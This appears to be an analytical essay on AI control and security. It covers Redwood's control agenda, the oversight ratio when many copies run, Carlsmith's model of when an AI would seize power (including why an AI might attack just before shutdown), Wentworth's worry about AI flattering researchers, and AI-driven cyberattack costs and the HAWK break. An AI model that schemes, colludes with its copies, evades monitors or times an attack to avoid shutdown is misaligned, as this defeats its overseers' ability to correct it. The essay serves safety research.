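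Limiting a model's actions also does little to prevent bad advice. A program can block an email, but it can't check whether a favourable review written by a model is honest. If an official relies on a model's analysis of a weapons programme, a malicious model could mislead her without using any tools. Rescorla calls this kind of defence "at best a partial solution", and expects that agents won't be acceptably secure for years.

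## The AI control agenda: hostile intent, limited ability

Rescorla would treat a model as malicious and rely on limits to what it can do. AI control starts from the same idea. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (2024) sets out the argument.

Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, worries most about scheming, in which an AI acts to maximise its chance of eventually seizing power. A schemer would hide its aims and might behave well until it saw a good opportunity. Developers have two defences. Alignment is meant to produce an AI that doesn't scheme, and control is meant to stop a scheming AI from succeeding. A schemer causes a catastrophe only if both fail. If alignment has a 20% chance of failing, and control has a 10% chance of failing against a schemer, the risk of such a catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%.

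Redwood relies on limits to the AI's abilities because they are easier to establish than its aims. A schemer could pass for a well-meaning AI, but an AI that can't break into a server won't do so, whatever its motives. Redwood compares this to how careful companies treat their staff. Such companies can't rule out that some employees secretly work for someone else, so they try to stay secure even if some do.

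Control therefore uses worst-case reasoning about what the AI wants and a budget test for what it can do, with ability in place of money. The adversary class is every AI up to a certain level of ability, whatever its aims. (Yudkowsky's omnipotence test does the reverse, since it removes every limit on ability and relies on what the AI wants.)

A budget test is unreliable if the estimate of the budget is wrong. Redwood thinks that if a developer estimates a scheming AI's chance of causing a catastrophe at under 1%, the real chance is probably more like 5% to 20%, because the developer may have overlooked a good attack or underestimated the AI. With the 20% chance of scheming from the example above, the overall risk would be 1% to 4%, rather than the developer's estimate of below 0.2%.

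Redwood also says that control won't work for arbitrarily powerful AIs. People and the weaker AIs they trust have to check what the powerful AI does, and they can't do this if it is too much more capable than they are. Redwood has in mind the first AIs that could substantially reduce the danger from later ones, for instance by speeding up safety research.

Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt discussed this limit with a critic in *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?* (2024). The critic expected control to fail at some point as AIs improved, and wanted to know what developers would do with controlled AIs before then. Greenblatt agreed that developers need a plan and said it would be embarrassing not to have one. His suggestions included using the controlled AIs to build others that people could safely trust with full power, and working with governments to delay anything more powerful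 for a long time. He said that Redwood chose the word "control" because it suggests a need for continued vigilance. A company that believes its AI is aligned may relax, which is dangerous if only the company's precautions were keeping it safe.

The October 2026 report by Järviniemi and colleagues on the Mythos 5 incident implies that developers shouldn't assume a model has good intent just because it can correctly say who would get hurt.

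### An insider's access and an outsider's numbers

Shlegeris, one of the main advocates of AI control, compares AIs that work inside an AI company with the people the company already has to guard against. In *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* (2025), he starts with outsiders, such as Facebook's users. Facebook has far too many users for staff to check what each one does, so it relies on software that enforces fixed rules. For example, users shouldn't be able to read a stranger's private messages, whatever they type into a post. This is feasible because users need only a few kinds of access.

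Facebook's engineers need much broader access than users do, since they write the software that enforces the rules. Fixed rules can't cover everything engineers do, so the company has colleagues review their code and approve sensitive commands. This is practical because Facebook has far fewer engineers than users. An engineer also can't keep trying different ways past the defences, because the company can fire her or have her arrested if it catches her.

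Shlegeris argues that AIs combine the hard parts of both problems. An AI that does an engineer's job will need an engineer's access, and there may be far more copies of it than people to check them. Suppose a company has 200 engineers who can each review ten changes a day, and 10,000 copies of an AI that each make ten changes a day. The engineers can then review only 2,000 of the 100,000 daily changes, or 2%.

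He thought that security teams at AI companies were preparing too little for this. These teams often pictured AIs as outsiders who would work through small, locked-down systems. But he wasn't sure that AIs would need broad access, and several readers, including some who work in IT or security, thought they wouldn't.

A systems administrator replied that large companies already try not to give any one insider too much access. For example, the people who run most of the computers may be unable to alter the logs of their own actions. A company could similarly separate the computers that run an AI from the tools the AI uses, and investigate anything that crosses the boundary. Another reader guessed that a company could get at least 80% of the benefit of its AIs with no more than 20% of the access, and could let an AI request more.

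A third pointed out that some of the reasons for giving people broad access don't apply to AIs. An employee who had to repeat one step a thousand times, and ask for permission each time, would quit. An AI wouldn't, and it can read up on a new task almost instantly. So the company can give each copy one narrow job and access to only the few database entries it needs.

(One of these replies was much weaker. A reader with an IT background wrote that a properly aligned AI is easier to control than a person, because it won't plug in a USB stick it found in the car park. That is probably true, but whether the AI is properly aligned is the thing in doubt.)

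The main reply to the practitioners is about incentives. One reader wanted companies to lock down their AIs but didn't expect them to, because a single AI that does a whole job is cheaper and easier to build than several with different permissions. Someone replied that human programmers would also work faster with unrestricted access, but most companies still restrict it.

The practitioners seem to be right that companies can choose whether to give an AI broad access, at least for routine work. They have less choice when the job itself is sensitive, such as redesigning the company's security software or training its next model. One reader expected companies to split AIs into narrow roles, as they do with staff, but doubted that this would stop a very capable misaligned AI. Calling an AI an insider, as Pistillo and colleagues want the US government to do, doesn't determine how much access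 it should have.

### What an AI has to lose

In the deterrence test, the loss is large for an employee who considers robbing her company, since she could lose her job and go to prison. One of Shlegeris's readers noted that current AI agents have nothing comparable to lose. A model that is already running also needs almost no extra resources to make an attempt.

Dismissal is also a less practical threat against an AI. Another comment on Shlegeris's comparison describes a company with 100 programmers, one of whom keeps releasing insecure code. The company can fire him and lose 1% of its programmers. If the programmers are all copies of one model and a copy misbehaves, any response by the company has to affect all 100.

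Copies of an AI share one set of weights, so they have the same flaws. Suppose each of 100 employees independently has a 1% chance of being willing to sabotage the company. The chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, but there will rarely be more than two or three. If the 100 workers are instead copies of an AI that has a 1% chance of being willing, there is a 99% chance that none is willing and a 1% chance that all are.

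A second opinion is much less useful when it comes from a copy of the same AI. If one employee writes a program and another checks it, and each independently has a 1% chance of being a saboteur, the chance that both are is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. If one copy checks another's work, the chance is one in 100. A reader made the same point about an accountant and an electrician, who would struggle to agree on a plan to rob their client but would find it much easier if they shared a brain.

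However, copies may not always cooperate. In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) points out that each copy might want power only for itself, like clones of a ruthless egoist. Developers can also make it hard for copies to communicate. Carlsmith still expects copies to have much more similar aims than AIs from different companies.

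An AI can't be sent to prison, but it can still lose its chance to act if it is caught. Redwood would count catching an AI in the act as a success, because everyone would then know that the AI was hostile and its developers would be far more likely to shut it down. Shared weights help the defender because evidence against one copy is evidence against every copy.

Suppose that each attempt by any copy has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a 1% chance of getting caught, and otherwise comes to nothing. If the developer shuts down every copy the first time it catches one, the chance that a catastrophe comes first is

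0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01) ≈ 9%

This is the most the copies can achieve, however many there are and however often they try. But if the developer catches one copy and leaves the others running, 1,000 attempts have about a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe (1 − 0.999^1000). Much of the value of catching an AI therefore depends on what the developer does next, and Redwood claims only that catching one would make a shutdown more likely.

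The risk of losing the chance to attack later deters an AI only if it expects that later chance to be better. Suppose an attempt today would succeed 10% of the time. An attempt next year would succeed 30% of the time, but there is only a 50% chance that the AI will still be running. Waiting gives it a 15% chance of success, so it waits. If it learns that its developers will replace it tomorrow, waiting is worth nothing, and it has a reason to take the 10% chance today. So this kind of deterrence may only postpone an attack, and it is weakest when the developers are about to switch the AI off.

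### When seizing power would be worthwhile

Carlsmith has a more general account of when an AI would find it rational to seize power. The AI has to make plans and act on them, and it has to care about results far enough ahead for power to be useful. An AI that cares only about finishing a coding task in the next ten minutes may not have time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help. If it meets these conditions, its choice depends on five things:

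- satisfaction (S), or how good its best option is if it doesn't seize power
- ambition (A), or how much it values the power it would gain
- inhibition (I), or how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way
- failure aversion (F), or how much it dislikes trying and failing
- the chance of success (p)

In a simple version of the framework, the AI tries to seize power if

p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S

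This adds two factors to the deterrence test: how content the attacker already is and whether she has scruples. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She would have a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would have to lie and steal, then live abroad under a false name.

Suppose she values the money and life in exile at 4, her dislike of lying and stealing subtracts 1 from that, getting caught would be a loss of 3, and keeping her job is worth 0.5. With a 50% chance of success, the attempt is worth 0.5 × (4 − 1) − 0.5 × 3 = 0, so she keeps her job. She would try it if her chance of success were above about 58%. If the company improved her pay and conditions until the job was worth 1.5, she would need a 75% chance. If her dislike of lying and stealing were 4, she wouldn't try even if success were certain.

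Carlsmith distinguishes "option control", which changes what an AI can do, from "motivation control", which changes what it wants. He thinks AI safety researchers have focused too much on the extremes, where an AI is either trustworthy with any amount of power or harmless whatever it wants. Redwood's approach is close to the second extreme. Societies use both kinds of control to prevent crime, by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong.

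Combining control measures with incentives can work where neither would be enough alone. Greenblatt, for instance, would like to offer AIs a deal in return for their work, because he thinks it would be wrong to use AIs that really don't want to work for people. In Carlsmith's terms, a good deal would also raise the AI's satisfaction. But the developer would then have to know something about what the AI wants, and a schemer could pretend to be content. Worst-case assumptions are meant to avoid relying on such knowledge.

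An earlier version of the framework, Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), uses it to examine the classic argument that an advanced AI would take over the world. He thinks the argument depends heavily on takeover being very easy. If the AI is almost certain to succeed, p is close to 1 and its fear of failure makes no difference. If there are many ways to succeed, it can probably find one that it has no inhibitions about, so I is close to zero. What remains is

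A > S

The AI then takes over if it would gain anything at all. Carlsmith mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI whose task is to make at least one paperclip and that takes over the world to keep checking that it has made one. This makes sense only if the AI gives up almost nothing by taking over. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a paperclip and also to spend the week with his family. If taking over the world required a month away from home, he would probably make the paperclip, accept a small doubt about whether it exists, and stay with his family.

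If takeover isn't easy, whether an AI would attempt it depends on details such as the kind of takeover available. Someone who would accept a peaceful kingdom as a gift may not want it if he had to destroy it with nuclear weapons first. An AI could find power useful for almost any goal, which is a reason for concern but isn't enough to show that it would try to take over.

AI control can be described as an attempt to keep takeover from becoming easy. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI could take over easily if AI improves very fast. He doesn't think this is inevitable, because many slightly weaker AIs would exist by then and could help guard against it. But he expects restricting a superintelligent AI to take a great deal of work by AIs that are nearly as capable, and those AIs might side with it. This is close to the limit Redwood describes, where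 the guards people can trust are too weak, leaving only stronger ones that may not be trustworthy.

### Is most of the danger later?

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), John Wentworth argues that control deals with a small part of the problem. He considers 2% to 20% a sensible estimate of the chance that an early, roughly human-level AI schemes successfully. But he expects most of the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of human power, to come from the much stronger AIs that follow.

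In Wentworth's typical disaster, a company builds an AI that can do research and asks it how to align a superintelligence. The AI isn't scheming, but it produces what he calls "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The company can't safely test the answer, because that would mean building a superintelligence. It believes the problem is solved, goes ahead, and finds out too late that it isn't. In one variation, the AI flatters the researchers by finding clever arguments for ideas they already like. In another, the company's leaders only want their safety team to make the project look responsible.

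A reader asked whether people could trust such an AI once it had solved long-standing problems in physics or biology, and Wentworth thought not. He expects AIs to make real breakthroughs where people can check the answer and to produce slop where they can't, because training rewards whatever evaluators approve of, including answers they approve by mistake. This is a good reason not to treat an AI's success in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, as evidence that it is reliable about alignment.

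Another reader quantified Wentworth's argument. He assumed a 10% risk of catastrophe from early AI and a 99% risk from later AI. He also assumed that spending an extra billion dollars on either stage would roughly double humanity's odds of surviving it.

| Extra spending | Early risk | Later risk | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 99% | 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.90% |
| $1 billion on control | 5% | 99% | 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.95% |
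| $1 billion on alignment | 10% | 98% | 0.90 × 0.02 = 1.80% |

Spending on alignment adds 0.9 percentage points and spending on control adds 0.05, so alignment does 18 times as much good. The reader nevertheless thought his model supported spending billions on both. With eight billion people, 0.05 percentage points is equivalent to saving four million lives, at $250 each. On these figures, control is well worth a billion dollars, but someone with only one billion should spend it on alignment, which is much of Wentworth's argument.

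The comparison depends almost entirely on how much each kind of research reduces the 99% later risk. If a billion dollars of alignment research reduced that risk only to 98.95%, it would add 0.045 percentage points to the chance of survival, slightly less than control research would. If control research reduced the later risk to 98% as well as halving the early risk, the chance of survival would be 0.95 × 0.02 = 1.9%, which is better than alignment research achieves. The reader assumed that control research leaves the later risk unchanged, and several replies to Wentworth disputed this.

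An early AI that schemes could sabotage the research meant to make later AIs safe, or escape and give itself to someone who would start a race to build a superintelligence. Preventing either would also make the later stage less dangerous. Shlegeris, who wrote the main reply, considers getting useful work out of scheming AIs part of control research. Another reader suggested that controlled AIs could produce convincing evidence of the danger, which might persuade people to slow down. One reply proposed that the first controlled AIs only need to help build successors at least as trustworthy as people, which should be easier than aligning a superintelligence directly.

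Control could also make the later stage worse. Companies can use controlled AIs to build stronger AIs as well as to study safety, so one critic thought safety research wouldn't catch up without an agreement to pause. Greenblatt had accepted in the earlier dialogue that this could make control research harmful on balance. He added that misaligned AIs might want progress in AI to outpace safety research, in which case leaving them uncontrolled would be even worse. Another concern was that control might prevent the small disasters that would make people take the danger seriously. One reply was that alignment research could have the same effect, and that control might let people catch an AI doing something bad, which would also serve as a warning.

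None of this does much about slop from an AI without harmful intent. Shlegeris supports work on that problem but thinks it needs somewhat different methods. He called Wentworth's post a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but a very unconvincing argument for giving control less than, say, 20% of all safety research. He thought stopping early AIs from escaping or sabotaging research was clearly worthwhile, although he hadn't justified in detail a numerical estimate of its importance.

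Eight months later Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their main disagreement but hadn't yet argued about it. Wentworth expects scheming by early AIs to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

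## What happens to both methods when AI makes attacks cheaper

AI control, like any budget test, relies on an estimate of what an attacker can do, and such estimates go out of date. If computers double in speed every 18 months, Böhme and Moore's four-year key search takes three months for someone who starts in six years, less than a week for someone who starts in 12, and about half an hour for someone who starts in 24. The message is safe for less than the full four years, because an attacker who waits 18 months and then buys a computer twice as fast needs only two more years and finishes six months before someone who started straight away.

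A claim such as "this attack costs $1 million" therefore needs an expiry date, which is when the cost falls to what the attackers in question can spend. Let C be the cost today, B the attackers' budget and r the factor by which the cost falls each year. The claim expires after

log(C/B) / log(r) years

If computing speed doubles every 18 months and the cost of an attack halves in the same time, r is about 1.6. An attack that costs $1 million today would then cost about $10,000 in ten years.

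AI could make r much larger. Suppose, for illustration, that it makes attacks 13 times cheaper every year. The table shows how the cost of a $1 million attack would change at each rate.

| Years from now | Cost if speed doubles every 18 months | Cost if it falls 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | $630,000 | $77,000 |
| 2 | $397,000 | $5,900 |
| 3 | $250,000 | $455 |

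At the faster rate, someone with $10,000 can afford the attack after about 22 months. A defender who makes the attack ten times as expensive delays that date by about five years at the slower rate, but by less than 11 months at the faster one.

The 13-fold rate is an assumption, and it would be too high for an attack with large expenses that AI doesn't reduce. If $200,000 of the $1 million pays accomplices to move stolen money, and their fees don't fall, the attack costs about $262,000 after one year and never less than $200,000. The cost can also fall much faster than 13-fold when a new model does something that earlier models couldn't do at any price.

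Some prices for hacking tasks allow a rough check. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives figures from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) comparing pairs of models on tasks both solved reliably. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost about $15 a task, against $6 for the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost about $12.50, against 28 cents for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, these two open models perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

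The first pair shows a 2.5-fold fall in price over four to seven months, equivalent to a 5-fold to 16-fold fall per year, which fits the assumption. The second pair shows a 45-fold fall, which is far faster. But these are different companies' prices, and a company may charge little to attract customers. A 13-fold yearly fall is plausible for hacking tasks, but two pairs of models can't rule out a very different rate. Prices like FAR.AI's for jailbreaks are most useful when dated.

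How much an expired estimate matters depends on whether the defender can replace the defence in time. She can change a password or update a program, but Böhme and Moore point out that a loss of confidentiality is virtually impossible to undo. Suppose a hospital wants its records to stay out of reach of anyone with $10,000 for ten years. If the cost of an attack falls 13-fold a year, it has to start at

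$10,000 × 13^10 ≈ $1.4 quadrillion

That is more than ten times what the world economy produces in a year, so no estimate of hackers' expenses could support such a promise. A cipher could support one, because even if the cost of trying keys fell 13-fold a year, 37 extra bits of key would make up for ten years of that decline.

### A hardened network for $168

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network so far. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Nobody deliberately planted a way in. Three OpenAI models tried to take administrative control of the part of the network that held the company's research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the times and costs.

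| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reports 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. If the model's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12. Even at 78%, an attacker would spend only about $215 per success.

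The change was sudden. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to attack Zero Energy, so its attempts could not show what a successful attack would cost, but the next model completed one for $429.

Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be in practice. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no staff or AI system to respond to an intrusion. One standard Windows protection was off, the software lacked recent updates, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and unlike most companies' networks, which rely heavily on cloud services. But AISI noted that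 better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results. So $168 is an upper limit on the cost of breaking into this network as AISI set it up, not an estimate for a real company.

The lack of defenders may be the most important of these conditions. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra earlier in the autumn, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 100% in simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests of evasion, though, the two models scored almost the same, at 52% and 51%. GPT-6 Astra also had no success against fully hardened targets. An intruder who needs 15 hours on a network that nobody is watching may not get 15 hours on one with a competent security team. (Irregular's results don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, which came later.)

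GPT-5.6 Sol did well in Irregular's simulations but failed every time on Zero Energy, so success on one set of networks was a poor guide to success on a harder one. An estimate of the cost to attack can be wrong in the same way if testers measure it on easy targets and apply it to hard ones.

### What attackers have done so far

Cheap attacks also weaken the economic protection that Florêncio and Herley described, in which most people are safe because targeting them individually costs too much. Suppose a hacker's work on one small firm costs $10,000 and succeeds one time in ten. The attack pays only if the firm has something worth more than $100,000 to a thief. If an AI can do the same work for $200, the threshold falls to $2,000, and a great many firms that weren't worth attacking before become profitable targets, even though their defences haven't changed.

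In November 2026 the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers had combined tools built for security testers with cheap open models or illegally resold access to others. These tools work fast, search exhaustively and cost little to run on many targets at once.

The same assessment is also the best evidence against alarm. The attackers used no new weaknesses, and the NCSC wrote that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. The attacks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier. If this is right, AI has so far lowered the cost of attacking careless organisations much more than the cost of attacking careful ones.

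The NCSC can describe only the attacks that somebody noticed, so it is most likely to miss quiet ones. Its evidence also reflects what criminals were using in the autumn. On 1 December, a week after the reassuring assessment, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warning that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

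The two posts are compatible. The November attackers used cheap models, whereas the models that broke into Zero Energy had no safeguards, and the public can't get them in that form. If open models stay four to seven months behind, criminals could have something comparable by about the middle of 2027. That gives organisations a few months to do what the NCSC recommended in November.

AI makes defence cheaper as well. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in a November speech that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of weaknesses in a single update, and that Linux's developers had fixed more than a thousand in a month (reported by Martin, 2026, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Each fix removes a possible attack, but only for people who install it.

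It is less clear whether defenders gain as much as attackers. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. This seems right for AI that acts by itself. A hospital that lets an AI reconfigure its network risks disconnecting its own equipment, while a criminal hardly cares if a failed attempt breaks something. It is less obviously true when developers use AI to find and fix bugs before release, because they can check each change first.

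### The attack on HAWK

Worst-case claims can also become outdated. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets people check who wrote a message and whether anyone has altered it. It was designed to resist quantum computers and was a candidate to become an American standard. Experts had reviewed it for two years before Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000 (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026).

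For the smallest version of HAWK, the work needed to recover a key fell from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. If a computer could run the new attack in three hours, the old one would have taken it about 23,000 years.

HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that someone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could use it in an attack, but they didn't know whether anyone could find one. Mythos found one, and faster computers played no part. The claim that no attacker could break HAWK in a given number of steps had always depended on the belief that attackers couldn't find such shortcuts.

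The two kinds of claim therefore fail in different ways. An estimate that a DES key-search machine would cost $20 million could be correct in 1977 and out of date by 1998, because chips got cheaper. The claim about HAWK's smallest key was wrong from the day its designers made it, but nobody knew until 2026. This second kind of failure is much harder to predict, because the discovery of a shortcut doesn't follow a trend the way chip prices do.

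In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green finds it concerning that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. It combined well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, and the researcher who worked with Mythos wasn't an expert on lattices. Green argues that public-key cryptography depends on a handful of problems that people believe are hard, and that too few people have studied them for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. Two years of expert review is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, since it may mean that a few specialists worked on the scheme between other projects.

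Unlike the $168, the $100,000 paid for inventing the attack, so anyone who wants to use it against HAWK now has to pay only for the computing. Pavlovic hoped that the difficulty of inventing attacks might give defenders some security, but the HAWK attack suggests that inventing them can become cheap.

The damage was limited because nobody was using HAWK to protect anything, and Anthropic says the larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but remove much of the efficiency that made HAWK attractive. Human researchers had also broken candidates for such standards without AI. One attack, on SIKE, took an hour on a laptop.

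Some worst-case claims have held up much better. Anthropic also had Mythos look for attacks on AES, the cipher that replaced DES, and spent about as much. The model made the best attack on a weakened version of AES, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, 200 to 800 times faster. But the attack doesn't work on the full cipher, and even on the weakened version it still requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, which is impossible in practice. Green expects ciphers like AES to hold up better than public-key schemes because their designers can make them deliberately messy. A public-key scheme needs a neat mathematical structure, which an attacker may find a way to exploit.

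The HAWK result was also easier to check than the AES result. Anyone can run the HAWK attack and see whether it recovers the key, while two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES result. Green warns that models are even better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones. This is a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers, because an attacker can try a hundred ideas from an unreliable AI and keep the one that works. If the same AI tells a defender that her system is secure, she has no similar test to confirm it.

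### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof that a computer can check solves part of that problem, because the defender doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it. Such proofs take a lot of work to write by hand. The one for seL4, an operating-system kernel, was about 23 times as long as the program. AI may reduce that work. An applied cryptographer who commented on Green's post hopes that language models will lead to much wider use of such proofs, both for theorems and for the programs that implement them.

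Suppose an AI writes a proof that an image viewer can't crash with a memory error on any file up to ten megabytes. This is a worst-case claim with explicit limits. Testing couldn't establish it, because there are too many possible files. Unlike an estimate of what an attack costs, it also doesn't go out of date when attacks get cheaper. If no input within the limits causes a memory error, an attacker who can search for a thirteenth of the cost next year still won't find one.

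Freedom from one kind of crash is a much narrower property than the confidentiality that seL4's proof covers. Cheap proofs of it would still be valuable, because attackers often break into computers through memory errors, and few owners of free software can pay experts to rule those errors out.

Like seL4's proof, this one could miss an attack that relies on timing. Green notes that it often takes a human expert to check that a theorem states what people actually want to know. Attackers can also bypass the proven part. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from four companies reached real systems outside the tests, in most cases using basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords, that no proof about memory errors would have stopped.

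Proving that an AI model's safeguards will hold seems hard, because nobody has a precise definition of a harmful answer. Proofs are more feasible for the ordinary program around the model. Rescorla's calendar assistant can act only through requests that such a program carries out, and a proof could establish that the program never sends an email, whatever the request. A more capable model couldn't get around this by rephrasing its request, though it could still try to persuade the user to send the email.
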